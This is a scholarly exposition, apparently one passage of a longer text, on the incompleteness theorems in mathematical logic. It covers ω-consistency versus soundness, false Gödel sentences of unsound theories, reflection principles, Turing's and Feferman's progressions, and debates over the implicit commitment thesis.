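The second theorem matters more for what one theory can prove about another. Hilbert, for example, wanted to prove mathematical theories consistent by finitary reasoning. But if a theory S is part of T and proves Con_T, then T proves Con_T too, and by the second theorem T is inconsistent. So if all finitary reasoning can be carried out in PA, it cannot establish the consistency of PA or of any stronger system. In *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Raatikainen concludes that Gödel refuted Hilbert's program in its original form, on the assumption that some formal system captures finitary mathematics.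 He finds this assumption natural, but notes that scholars disagree about what the program required.

### "T cannot prove it" and "nobody can know it"

The second theorem concerns the proofs in a single formal system, T. It does not imply that the consistency of T is unknowable, or even hard to prove. If T does not prove a sentence, another system does, namely T with that sentence added as an axiom. Such a proof is no evidence for the sentence, because anyone who doubted the sentence would doubt the axiom.

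More informative proofs of consistency exist for many theories, including PA. The simplest for PA is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths, so every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. Mathematicians can carry out this argument in set theory, where truth in the standard model is definable, but not in PA, because no formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences. Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof of 1936 uses a form of induction that PA cannot prove, instead of the notion of arithmetical truth.

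Such proofs use principles that PA lacks, so they may not persuade someone who seriously doubts PA. The evidence for consistency varies by system. Raatikainen considers it overwhelming for elementary arithmetic and thinks one can perhaps even speak of mathematical certainty. For set theory with axioms asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist, the only reasons he sees for confidence are that the axioms seem to describe a coherent notion and that nobody has derived a contradiction so far.

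The same evidence supports the Gödel sentence G, since T proves that G is equivalent to Con_T. Raatikainen disputes some writers' claim that people can simply see that G is true, perhaps because it seems to assert its own unprovability. He points to a system called ML, which the philosopher W. V. Quine published in 1940 in a book that ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that ML was inconsistent, so every sentence of the system was provable in it, including its Gödel sentence, which was therefore false.

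## How far ω-consistency falls short of soundness, 1955–2023

Gödel's paper shows that ω-consistency is stronger than consistency, but not that it is weaker than soundness, let alone "much weaker", as Gödel claimed. Showing that it is weaker requires an ω-consistent theory with a false theorem, and he gave no example.

Salehi suggests that Gödel may have relied on an indirect argument that some ω-consistent theories are unsound. Arithmetic can express ω-consistency but not soundness, so the two conditions must differ. Since every sound theory is ω-consistent, they can differ only if some ω-consistent theory is unsound.

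This argument, like Gödel's 1930 comparison of truth and provability, gives no specific example. Georg Kreisel published one in 1955, in a review of a paper by Leon Henkin.

### Adding true sentences to an ω-consistent theory

In Salehi's presentation, Kreisel's proof depends on a lemma about formal systems T that contain PA. If T is ω-consistent and C is a true Σ₃ sentence, then T + C is ω-consistent too.

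1. C has the form ∃x∀yB(x,y), where B is Σ₁. Since C is true, there is a number k such that B(k,n) is true for every n.
2. Each B(k,n) is a true Σ₁ sentence, so Q proves it.
3. T + ¬C proves ¬∀yB(k,y), because ¬C denies that any x has this property.
4. By lines 2 and 3, T + ¬C is ω-inconsistent.
5. By Isaacson's lemma, at least one of T + C and T + ¬C is ω-consistent, so T + C is.

It follows that an ω-consistent T proves no false Π₃ sentence. The negation of a false Π₃ sentence is equivalent to a true Σ₃ sentence, so T remains ω-consistent when we add the negation. But if T proved the false sentence, adding its negation would make T inconsistent.

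### Kreisel's sentence

Let ω-Con(T) be the Π₃ sentence that expresses the ω-consistency of T. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K such that

PA ⊢ K ↔ ¬ω-Con(T + K).

K amounts to the statement that adding K itself to T gives an ω-inconsistent theory. That statement is equivalent to a Σ₃ sentence, and we can choose K to be Σ₃ as well. Suppose T is ω-consistent.

1. If K were true, then T + K would be ω-inconsistent, by the equivalence.
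2. But K would then be a true Σ₃ sentence, and by the lemma T + K would be ω-consistent.
3. So K is false.
4. By the equivalence, T + K is ω-consistent.

T + K is therefore ω-consistent but not sound, since its axiom K is false. The argument resembles the liar paradox. If T is sound and we replace "ω-inconsistent" with "unsound" in the paraphrase, K becomes a sentence that is true if and only if it is false. Kreisel's sentence does not lead to a paradox, because an ω-consistent theory can have a false axiom.

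PA also proves that K is equivalent to ¬ω-Con(T), much as T proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con_T. If K holds, T + K is ω-inconsistent, so T is ω-inconsistent by the lemma, which PA can prove. Conversely, if T is ω-inconsistent, so is T + K, and therefore K holds.

Kreisel's theory T + K thus has the same theorems as T + ¬ω-Con(T), which Rosser showed to be ω-consistent in 1937. Lajevardi and Salehi (2021), in *There May Be Many Arithmetical Gödel Sentences*, therefore name Rosser's theory as the oldest known example of an ω-consistent, unsound theory. Salehi writes that, as far as he knows, Kreisel's review was the first to prove in print that ω-consistency is weaker than soundness. The two claims are compatible because Rosser's theorem was about what an ω-consistent theory can prove, and it takes a further observation to see that the added axiom is false.

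The lemma does not extend to true Π₃ sentences. Let K be the Kreisel sentence of PA. The theory PA + K is ω-consistent, but ¬K is equivalent to a true Π₃ sentence, and adding that sentence to PA + K produces a contradiction.

PA + K also proves its own Kreisel sentence, just as PA + ¬Con_PA refutes its own Gödel sentence. Salehi adapts Rosser's method to ω-consistency and constructs, for every ω-consistent formal system T containing PA, a true Π₃ sentence M such that T + M and T + ¬M are both ω-consistent. M expresses that for any formula that makes T + ¬M ω-inconsistent, a formula with a smaller code makes T + M ω-inconsistent.

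### The order of strength

A theory is Σₙ-sound if it proves no false Σₙ sentence, and Πₙ-sound if it proves no false Πₙ sentence. For theories that contain Q, 1-consistency is the same as Σ₁-soundness. A Σₙ-sound theory is also Πₙ₊₁-sound, because if it proves ∀xB(x), where B is Σₙ, then it proves B(m) for every number m. Since the theory is Σₙ-sound, all these instances are true, so ∀xB(x) is true.

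Each condition in the following table is strictly stronger than the one above it:

| Condition on T | Theorems that must be true | A theory that meets this condition but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | Π₁ | PA + ¬Con_PA |
| T + Con_T is consistent | Π₁ | PA + Pr_S(⌜H⌝) |
| T is 1-consistent | Σ₁ and Π₂ | PA + ¬Sound₁ |
| T is ω-consistent | Σ₂ and Π₃ | PA + K |
| T is sound | all | – |

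In the second row, S is PA + Con_PA and H is the Gödel sentence of S. In the fourth row, K is the Kreisel sentence of PA.

Sound₁ is the case n = 1 of Soundₙ, the sentence expressing that PA proves no false Σₙ sentence. Arithmetic can express Soundₙ for each fixed n because it can define truth for Σₙ sentences, though it cannot define truth for all sentences at once. PA + ¬Soundₙ is Σₙ-sound but ω-inconsistent.

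PA + ¬Soundₙ is ω-inconsistent because it proves every instance of Soundₙ and also proves that Soundₙ is false. Soundₙ is the generalization that, for every number y, if y codes a proof in PA of a Σₙ sentence, then that sentence is true. PA proves this for each particular number. If the number codes such a proof, PA proves the sentence and hence that it is true. If it does not, PA can verify that by calculation.

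The second incompleteness theorem shows that the theory is Σₙ-sound:

1. Suppose PA + ¬Soundₙ proves a false Σₙ sentence E. Then PA + ¬E proves Soundₙ.
2. If PA + ¬E were inconsistent, PA would prove E, and by Soundₙ, E would be true, contrary to the axiom ¬E. PA + ¬E can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By the second theorem, PA + ¬E is inconsistent. But ¬E is true, so PA + ¬E is sound, which is a contradiction.

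Salehi proves by a different construction that Σₙ-soundness does not guarantee ω-consistency for any n. For a given n, he starts with a true sentence ∀xB(x), where B is Σₙ, that PA cannot prove even with every true Πₙ sentence added as an axiom. He then adds ¬∀xB(x) and every sentence B(m) to the axioms of PA.

ω-consistency is therefore not one of the levels of soundness. PA + K is ω-consistent but proves a false Σ₃ sentence, while PA + ¬Sound₃ is Σ₃-sound but ω-inconsistent. "Much weaker" is a fair description of how little truth the condition guarantees, since nothing beyond Π₃ has to be true. In another respect ω-consistency is demanding. PA + ¬Sound₁₀₀₀ proves no false Σ₁₀₀₀ sentence, yet it is ω-inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem as he stated it does not apply. His proof works for this theory all the same, because the theory is 1-consistent.

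### Whether ω-consistency is a semantic notion

This mismatch supports Smoryński's opinion that ω-consistency is pointless, at least as an assumption for the first theorem. However, Salehi mentions that leading logicians such as Henkin studied and generalized it.

Salehi's argument against calling the notion semantic uses a theorem of Isaacson's about complete theories. The set of all true arithmetical sentences, which logicians call true arithmetic, is the only complete and ω-consistent theory that contains PA. Suppose T is such a theory, though not necessarily a formal system. Since T contains Q, it proves every true Δ₀ sentence. From there one can proceed one quantifier at a time:

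- If ∀xB(x) is true and T already proves every true instance B(m), then by ω-consistency it does not prove ¬∀xB(x). T is complete, so it proves ∀xB(x).
- If ∃xB(x) is true, then some instance B(m) is true. T proves that instance, and ∃xB(x) follows.

So T proves every true sentence, and because it is consistent, it proves no others.

There is no class of structures such that a theory is ω-consistent if and only if its axioms all hold in some member of the class. Suppose there were. PA + K is ω-consistent, so its axioms would hold in some member M. The set of all sentences that hold in M is a complete theory, and it would be ω-consistent because its axioms hold in M. By Isaacson's theorem, it would then be true arithmetic. This is a contradiction, because the set contains K, which is false.

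The argument refutes Smoryński if "semantic" means that some class of structures characterizes the notion in this way.

Isaacson's theorem also shows that the union of a growing sequence of ω-consistent theories can fail to be ω-consistent. Starting from PA + K, one can go through all arithmetical sentences in order and add each sentence or its negation, using Isaacson's lemma to keep the theory ω-consistent at every step. The union of these theories is complete and contains K, so by Isaacson's theorem it is not ω-consistent. Ordinary consistency is always preserved in such a union, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms and would already exist at some step.

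### "It is unprovable, and therefore true"

Unsound theories also complicate the question of when a Gödel sentence is true. In the introduction to his paper, Gödel remarks that his sentence says about itself that it is unprovable, and that since it is indeed unprovable, its truth follows "at once". Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, examine the general inference that a sentence is true if it says about itself that it has a certain property and does have that property. They take "A says about itself that it has the property F" to mean that the theory T proves A ↔ F(⌜A⌝), and on this reading the inference is invalid.

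For their counterexample, let T be any consistent but unsound theory that contains Q, and let E be a false sentence that T proves. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D such that

Q ⊢ D ↔ (E ↔ ¬Pr_T(⌜D⌝)).

1. Since T proves E, it also proves D ↔ ¬Pr_T(⌜D⌝), so D is a Gödel sentence for T.
2. T is consistent, so it does not prove D, and ¬Pr_T(⌜D⌝) is true.
3. E is false and ¬Pr_T(⌜D⌝) is true, so they are not equivalent. Since Q is sound, D is false.

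D is therefore unprovable, and T proves that D is equivalent to its own unprovability, but D is false. The inference fails because the equivalence in line 1, which was supposed to determine what D means, is a false theorem of T.

An even simpler case follows from a result of Salehi and Lajevardi (2016), in *On the Arithmetical Truth of Self-Referential Sentences*, that every false Π₁ sentence is a Gödel sentence for U = PA + ¬Con_PA. One such sentence is 0 = 1. U refutes 0 = 1, and it also proves that 0 = 1 is provable in U. It therefore refutes both sides of

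0 = 1 ↔ ¬Pr_U(⌜0 = 1⌝)

and proves the equivalence. U is consistent, so it does not prove 0 = 1. By the inference in question, 0 would equal 1. The true sentence Con_U is also a Gödel sentence for U, and U proves that Con_U and 0 = 1 are equivalent.

The same paper distinguishes eight readings of the inference, because the equivalence, the statement that A has the property, and the conclusion can each be about either truth or provability in T. If T is only assumed to be ω-consistent, six of the readings have counterexamples. The exceptions are the readings in which all three are about truth or all three are about provability. In the published version, Lajevardi and Salehi (2018) concede that some of the readings generalize Gödel's argument too far. Four of the eight require T to prove that A has the property, but by the second theorem a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable.

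Lajevardi and Salehi leave open whether Gödel made a mistake. They take the phrase "at once" to suggest that he saw no need for a further premise. But just before this remark he had listed soundness among the requirements of his method, and in the sketch the equivalence between [R(q); q] and its unprovability is true by construction, so the inference is valid.

The criticism applies better to some later textbooks. Early editions of Boolos and Jeffrey's book and of Mendelson's contain the inference without the premise it needs. The fourth edition of Boolos and Jeffrey's book omits the passage, and a later edition of Mendelson's includes the assumption that all theorems are true.

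### Premises that repair the inference

Let A be a Gödel sentence for a consistent theory T that contains PA. Any of the following assumptions is enough to show that A is true:

- *The equivalence A ↔ ¬Pr_T(⌜A⌝) is true as well as provable.* T does not prove A, so the right-hand side is true, and hence A is.
- *T is sound.* The equivalence is a theorem of T and is therefore true.
- *A is Π₁ and T + Con_T is consistent.* If A were false, Q would prove ¬A. T would then prove Pr_T(⌜A⌝) and hence ¬Con_T, so T + Con_T would be inconsistent.
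- *A is Π₃ and T is ω-consistent.* If A were false, ¬A would be equivalent to a true Σ₃ sentence, and T + ¬A would be ω-consistent by the lemma. But T + ¬A proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝), which is a false Σ₁ sentence.
- *A literally is the sentence ¬Pr_T(t), where t is a term whose value is the code of A.* This requires a language with enough function symbols, like the one in Kreisel's reply to Henkin. The equivalence is then trivially true.

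For Π₁ sentences, the assumption about T + Con_T is also necessary. If T proves ¬Con_T, every false Π₁ sentence is a Gödel sentence for T, for the same reason that 0 = 1 is one for U.

Lajevardi and Salehi prove that a theory is sound if and only if all its Gödel sentences are true, so nothing weaker than soundness guarantees their truth unless we restrict their form or how they are obtained. Suppose T has a false theorem E, and let G be any Gödel sentence for T. Because T proves E, it proves that E ∧ G is equivalent to G, and by D1 and D2 it also proves that E ∧ G is provable if and only if G is. E ∧ G is therefore a Gödel sentence for T, and it is false because E is.

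For the ω-consistent theory PA + K, this gives the false Gödel sentence K ∧ G. If G is Π₁, then K ∧ G is equivalent to a Σ₃ sentence, so the list's assumption about Π₃ sentences does not extend to Σ₃ sentences.

*On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* shows that, for n ≥ 2, all Σₙ Gödel sentences of a theory are true if and only if the theory is Σₙ-sound, and that the same holds with Πₙ in place of Σₙ. A Σ₁ Gödel sentence of a consistent theory is always false, because Q would prove it if it were true.

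This is compatible with the usual claim that consistency is enough for the truth of *the* Gödel sentence. That claim concerns a Π₁ sentence obtained from the diagonal lemma, and the sound theory Q already proves that this sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. But T's proof of the corresponding equivalence for E ∧ G uses the false theorem E.

### One Gödel sentence or many

In their 2021 paper, Lajevardi and Salehi conclude that one should not speak of "the" Gödel sentence of an unsound theory. Every unsound theory that contains PA has at least one true Gödel sentence and one false one. Smoryński had defended the expression in 1977 because a theory proves any two of its Gödel sentences equivalent, but an unsound theory can prove two sentences equivalent even when one is true and the other false.

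Christian Bennet and Rasmus Blanck replied in 2022 that the false sentences are not really Gödel sentences. In their view, one should use a sound base theory such as PA, not the unsound theory itself, to prove that a sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. They also presented the theorem about sound theories as a special case of the fact that a theory T is unsound if and only if, for every formula F(x), there is a false sentence A with T ⊢ A ↔ F(⌜A⌝).

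In *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)*, Lajevardi and Salehi (2023) accept that Bennet and Blanck's result generalizes one direction of their own theorem but not the other. In the other direction, they had shown that T is unsound if there is a false sentence of this kind for the single formula ¬Pr_T(x). Bennet and Blanck reach the same conclusion from a stronger assumption, that there is a false one for every formula.

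The 2021 paper had already considered the base-theory solution and acknowledged that it seems to remove the objection. The rejoinder argues that there would still be many Gödel sentences. Let IΣₙ be the part of PA that has induction only for Σₙ formulas. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence γₙ that IΣ₁ proves equivalent to "IΣₙ is consistent, and PA does not prove γₙ". For each n, PA proves that IΣₙ is consistent, so it also proves that γₙ is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA. Yet each γₙ includes a claim about the consistency of a different theory.

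All the γₙ are true, since PA is consistent. They differ in content but not in truth value, so this example answers a different question from the one that began the dispute. If the base theory is sound, the equivalence between a Gödel sentence and the statement that it is unprovable is true, and so every Gödel sentence of a consistent theory is true. Bennet and Blanck's restriction therefore removes the original difficulty, although it does not single out one sentence.

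Lajevardi and Salehi raise a further doubt about set theory, which has no generally accepted standard interpretation. Bennet and Blanck need only a sound theory of arithmetic inside set theory, but Lajevardi and Salehi are not convinced that there is always a unique way to find one. In their rejoinder, they also ask what justifies the assumption that PA is sound. Referees for the journal *Theoria* voted against publishing the rejoinder. The editor invited a revision, but Lajevardi and Salehi posted the text unchanged in October 2023.

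## Adding a statement of soundness from outside, 1939–2025

A consistent theory T that contains PA cannot prove Con_T, but someone who trusts T can add Con_T as an axiom. If T is sound, so is T + Con_T. Con_T is the weakest of four such additions, and each of the others expresses more of the claim that every theorem of T is true.

### Four statements of soundness

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, sets the four side by side:

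| Addition | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Consistency | the sentence ¬Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝) |
| Local reflection | Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A, for each sentence A |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x(Pr_T(⌜A(ẋ)⌝) → A(x)), for each formula A(x) |
| Global reflection | the sentence ∀x(Sent(x) ∧ Pr_T(x) → Tr(x)) |

In the third row, ⌜A(ẋ)⌝ stands for the code of the sentence formed by replacing the variable with the numeral for x. The axiom therefore means that, for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n) holds. Local reflection has a separate axiom for each of A(0), A(S0), A(SS0) and so on, whereas uniform reflection covers them all in one axiom. In the last row, Sent(x) means that x codes a sentence of T's language, and Tr is a new predicate for "true".

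Local reflection implies Con_T, by the instance for 0 = 1. The converse fails for PA. Consider the instance for ¬Con_PA:

Pr_PA(⌜¬Con_PA⌝) → ¬Con_PA.

Local reflection also implies Con_PA, so PA does not prove ¬Con_PA, which means that PA + Con_PA is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + Con_PA cannot prove its own consistency.

### What uniform reflection adds

Halbach credits Solomon Feferman with the result that, over PA, uniform reflection for T is equivalent to the scheme

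∀x Pr_T(⌜A(ẋ)⌝) → ∀xA(x).

If T proves every instance of a generalization, the generalization holds. T itself could not make this inference for its Gödel sentence.

Uniform reflection proves, for example, the sentence Sound₁, which local reflection does not prove. Sound₁ expresses that PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence. Let True₁(x) be an arithmetical formula that defines truth for Σ₁ sentences.

1. PA proves each Σ₁ sentence equivalent to the statement that True₁ holds of its code, and PA can verify that it does so for all of them. So PA proves that if the Σ₁ sentence with code x is provable in PA, then True₁(ẋ) is provable in PA.
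2. Uniform reflection for the formula True₁(x) states that if PA proves True₁(ẋ), then True₁(x).
3. Together, these imply that every Σ₁ sentence provable in PA is true, which is Sound₁.

Local reflection gives "if PA proves A, then A" for each Σ₁ sentence A separately, but it does not give Sound₁. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the first step of the following argument.

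1. Each instance Pr_PA(⌜A⌝) → A follows from PA and a true Π₁ sentence. If PA proves A, then PA already proves the instance. If PA does not prove A, then ¬Pr_PA(⌜A⌝) is a true Π₁ sentence that implies the instance.
2. Suppose PA with local reflection proves Sound₁. The proof uses only finitely many instances, so there is a true Π₁ sentence C such that PA + C proves Sound₁.
3. This is impossible, for the same reason that PA + ¬Sound₁ proves no false Σ₁ sentence: PA + C would prove its own consistency, although all its axioms are true.

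### Global reflection and a theory of truth

Global reflection is the only one of the four that states soundness in a single sentence, but that sentence means little without axioms for Tr. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) points out that without such axioms one could read "true" as "provable", and global reflection would add nothing to T.

The usual axioms resemble the clauses that Gödel sent to Bernays in 1931, which reduce the truth of a sentence to the truth of simpler ones. Halbach writes CT(T) for the theory that adds these axioms to T and extends T's axiom schemes, such as induction, to formulas containing Tr. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because Tr applies only to sentences that do not contain it.

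Starting from the truth of PA's axioms, CT(PA) proves by induction on the length of a proof that all of PA's theorems are true. This is global reflection for PA, and it implies uniform reflection because CT(PA) also proves Tr(⌜A(ẋ)⌝) ↔ A(x) for each arithmetical formula A(x).

Global reflection adds less strength when the axioms for truth are weaker. Halbach says that, as a rule of thumb, if the only axioms for Tr are equivalences such as Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, global reflection is only as strong as local or uniform reflection.

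### Turing's progression

PA + Con_PA is also a formal system that cannot prove its own consistency, so one can repeat the step. In 1939 Alan Turing investigated what happens if one repeats it endlessly. In the simplest case, T₀ is PA, and Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with the added axiom that Tₙ is consistent. The union of these theories is T_ω, where ω is the first ordinal after the finite numbers. Ordinals continue the count with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and adding the axiom that T_ω is consistent gives the theory at stage ω + 1.

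The consistency statement for T_ω requires an arithmetical description of its axioms, and hence a program that lists the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, .... Different programs can produce the same list yet lead to different consistency statements. Logicians therefore index the stages by notations for ordinals instead of the ordinals themselves, usually using Stephen Kleene's system. A notation for ω contains a program that outputs notations for larger and larger finite numbers. A program that fails to output an increasing sequence does not give a notation for any ordinal.

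Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it. The construction works for any Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It uses a program that, given n, checks the even numbers from 4 up to n. If each is the sum of two primes, the program outputs the ordinary notation for n. Otherwise it outputs a notation for the stage immediately after the limit that the program itself defines. A program can refer to its own code by a construction much like the diagonal lemma. Let L be the theory at the limit and L⁺ the next theory, L + Con_L.

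1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. From some n on, the program outputs the notation for L⁺. L contains every theory whose notation the program outputs, so it contains L⁺ and proves Con_L. By the second theorem, L is inconsistent.
2. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if L is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
3. Con_L is an axiom of L⁺, so L⁺ proves Goldbach's conjecture.

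None of these steps depends on whether the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, …, and L⁺ is a genuine stage ω + 1 with only true axioms. If it is false, L⁺ is inconsistent and proves the conjecture only because it proves every statement. Anyone can write the program today, but knowing whether to trust L⁺ requires first knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

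The encyclopedia article adds that the infinitely many consistency axioms before stage ω play no part in the proof. A strange description of PA's own axioms has the same effect:

*x is an axiom of PA, or x is the sentence 0 = 1 and Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample.*

If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But PA proves that the consistency statement built from this description implies the conjecture. Turing's proof needs stage ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage at which Kleene's notations allow such a description.

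No single notation works for every true Π₁ sentence. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger observe in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (2025) that the theory for such a notation would be a consistent formal system that proves all of these sentences, contrary to the first incompleteness theorem.

### Feferman's theorem and the sharp bounds

Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection would eventually prove every true arithmetical sentence. Feferman refuted this in 1962. The argument that reduced local reflection to true Π₁ sentences applies at every stage, so everything provable along a genuine notation already follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences. Iterating local reflection therefore never proves Sound₁, a true Π₂ sentence.

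Uniform reflection behaves very differently. Feferman proved that for every true arithmetical sentence, of any complexity, there is a notation along which iterated uniform reflection proves it. The ordinal can always be smaller than

ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

ω² is ω copies of ω placed end to end, ω³ is ω copies of ω², and ω^ω is the first ordinal larger than every finite power of ω.

Feferman's proof is notoriously intricate. Pakhomov and colleagues give shorter ones, along with sharper bounds. They iterate reflection along computable orders of the natural numbers, meaning orders for which a program can decide which of two numbers comes first. An order is a well-order if it has no infinite descending sequence. For a Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence A, one of their proofs has three steps:

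1. From A one can compute an order that has the form of ωⁿ if A is true. If A is false, the order consists of a copy of ωⁿ followed by further copies arranged like the rational numbers, so it has infinite descending sequences.
2. PA proves A if one adds induction along this order for every arithmetical formula.
3. Uniform reflection, iterated along the order with one more stage on top, proves that induction.

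The third step uses reflection to pass from instances to a generalization. Suppose an earlier stage proves induction up to each particular point below b. Uniform reflection for that stage then gives induction up to every point below b, and induction up to b follows. We cannot assume within PA that the order is a well-order, so the proof uses Löb's theorem to establish the result for all stages.

Every true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence is thus provable by iteration along an order of type ωⁿ + 1. Pakhomov and colleagues also show that ωⁿ is not enough, because some true Π₂ₙ sentence is not provable along any order of type ωⁿ or less whose linearity PA can verify.

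With Kleene's notations, which carry more information than a computable order, the bound for Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentences is ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1. For n = 0, this is Turing's ω + 1. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the bound is also sharp for each n but do not prove it. They show that every true arithmetical sentence appears before ω^ω and that no smaller ordinal is enough for all such sentences.

### Why the progressions do not find truths

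The first step of the new proof computes an order from A that is a well-order only if A is true, so deciding whether reflection along this order is safe amounts to deciding whether A is true. The encyclopedia article draws the same conclusion about Feferman's own construction, where recognizing the right notation is at least as hard as recognizing that the sentence is true.

No program can list only genuine notations and include one for each true Π₁ sentence. If one could, another program could list all the theorems of the corresponding theories. These theorems would form a sound formal system that proves every true Π₁ sentence, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

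For this reason, Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's theorem a negative result. An artificial notation can make even a very strong sentence provable at an early stage, so the number of iterations of reflection needed to prove a sentence does not generally measure its strength. With natural notations, the number is informative. Logicians also commonly allow a new stage only after an earlier stage has justified the order leading up to it. According to Halbach, starting from PA, this permits iteration through at least every ordinal below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The restriction gives up completeness and keeps only the stages that someone who began with PA could have reason to trust.

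### The implicit commitment thesis

That still does not explain why someone who accepts PA should take even the first step. In a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, Feferman described the larger systems as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean later named this idea the implicit commitment thesis in order to criticize it. In his formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in the same language that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

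The thesis needs some restriction. For example, someone who accepts the consistent theory U = PA + ¬Con_PA can hardly be committed to Con_U, because U refutes it. Dean restricts the thesis to ω-consistent theories. Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether such a condition applies to the theory they accept, so he imposes no such condition.

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai state the thesis for people who are justified in believing a theory, not merely those who accept it. They also try to derive reflection from simpler assumptions about commitment. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarizes their framework, which has two principles, invariance and reflection. Together, these imply that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to all of uniform reflection for it, although either principle alone is compatible with having no commitments beyond the theory itself.

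Brauer argues for a more modest version. He considers theories whose axioms are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them, and he assumes that the person accepts the theory under a definite description of its axioms. The argument has two premises:

- It is mathematically certain that if the axioms hold and A is provable from them, then A holds.
- Whatever follows with mathematical certainty from something mathematically certain is itself mathematically certain.

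If the axioms are certain, so is each instance of local reflection. The theory that adds these instances is then certain too, and the same argument applies to it. Brauer concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that a given formal system proves exactly the sentences that are mathematically certain, because the system's consistency would then also be certain, and the system could not prove it.

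Brauer's main example is Q, whose axioms seem beyond mathematical doubt. But PA already proves every instance of local reflection for Q, so the conclusion is hardly in dispute there. PA is the more important case. Because it has infinitely many axioms, "the axioms hold" can't be written out as a finite conjunction in the language of arithmetic, and stating it seems to require something like a truth predicate. Brauer replies that his argument concerns the structure of a person's reasons, which the person need not be able to articulate. This is a good answer to the objection that everyone who accepts PA would first have to learn a theory of truth, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts the first premise.

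Even if the thesis is right, a commitment to a theory's soundness is not evidence that the theory is true, because someone who accepts a false theory may be just as committed to its soundness. In *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, Gheorghiu (2026) recalls the philosopher Crispin Wright's warning that people may confuse discovering that they are committed to a theory's consistency with demonstrating that consistency.

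### Accepting the axioms and declining reflection

Dean objects that some coherent views justify a theory and nothing stronger. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. If a theory can be stable, a person can accept it for good reasons without having a reason to accept its reflection principles.

One of his two examples is William Tait's account of finitism, the kind of concrete reasoning that Hilbert wanted to use in consistency proofs. Tait identifies finitist reasoning with Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. That theory does not prove its own consistency, so on Tait's account a finitist has no finitist reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

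Brauer answers that this finitist never accepts the theory under a description. We make Tait's identification from outside. Finitists accept the particular principles, but they cannot recognize the whole system as something they accept, so Brauer's form of the thesis does not apply to them. His reply works, but it makes commitments depend partly on the description under which a theory is accepted, so two people could accept exactly the same theorems and have different commitments.

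Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view of PA. *A defense of Isaacson's thesis* (Dopico 2024) describes it as the claim that PA proves all and only those arithmetical truths that we grasp from our understanding of the structure of the natural numbers alone. On this view, Con_PA is true, but recognizing this takes ideas from outside arithmetic proper. Someone who accepts PA for Isaacson's reason therefore has no reason of the same kind to accept Con_PA.

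Here Brauer concedes that the fully general thesis fails, and he defends a slightly weaker one that he considers sufficient for the epistemology of people like us. The concession seems right, but Isaacson's view gives nobody a reason to doubt Con_PA, and someone who holds it can still accept Con_PA on other grounds. The example refutes only the claim that accepting the axioms, for whatever reason, already includes the commitment.

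Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza try to preserve the thesis by making it depend on those reasons. Their paper, *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*, takes up the views of Tait and Isaacson and Edward Nelson's ultrafinitism, which accepts only very weak systems of arithmetic. They divide implicit commitment into two components. One, the "semantic core", is fixed and contains minimal soundness requirements, such as that the axioms are true. The other varies with a person's justification for accepting the theory and may or may not include reflection principles.

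This makes room for all the positions in the dispute, but it weakens Feferman's claim that accepting PA leads to reflection. On the new account, acceptance leads to reflection only for people who accept PA for the right reasons. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that under reasonable assumptions, people who accept a theory merely as a useful instrument also have some implicit commitments, but weaker ones than people who accept it as a foundation.

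### What a proof of soundness presupposes

CT(PA) proves that all theorems of PA are true, and therefore that PA is consistent. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, notes that philosophers almost unanimously accept such arguments as valid but disagree about whether they can give anyone better grounds for believing that a theory is consistent.

The difficulty is in the first step of the proof, which establishes that the axioms are true. CT(PA) proves that the sentence "0 is not a successor" is true from the axiom that 0 is not a successor. It proves that the induction axioms are true by induction, applied to a formula containing Tr. Anyone who doubted an axiom of PA would also doubt the step that proves it true.

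A false theory can pass the same test. Let V be PA plus the axiom that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is inconsistent, and suppose this axiom is false. CT(V) is then consistent, and its proof that every theorem of V is true is formally as good as the one for PA. CT(V) derives the truth of the false axiom from the axiom itself.

The test does detect some errors. CT(PA) proves Con_PA, so CT(U) is inconsistent, and adding a theory of truth shows that U is unsound. But the test detects only errors that the added principles contradict.

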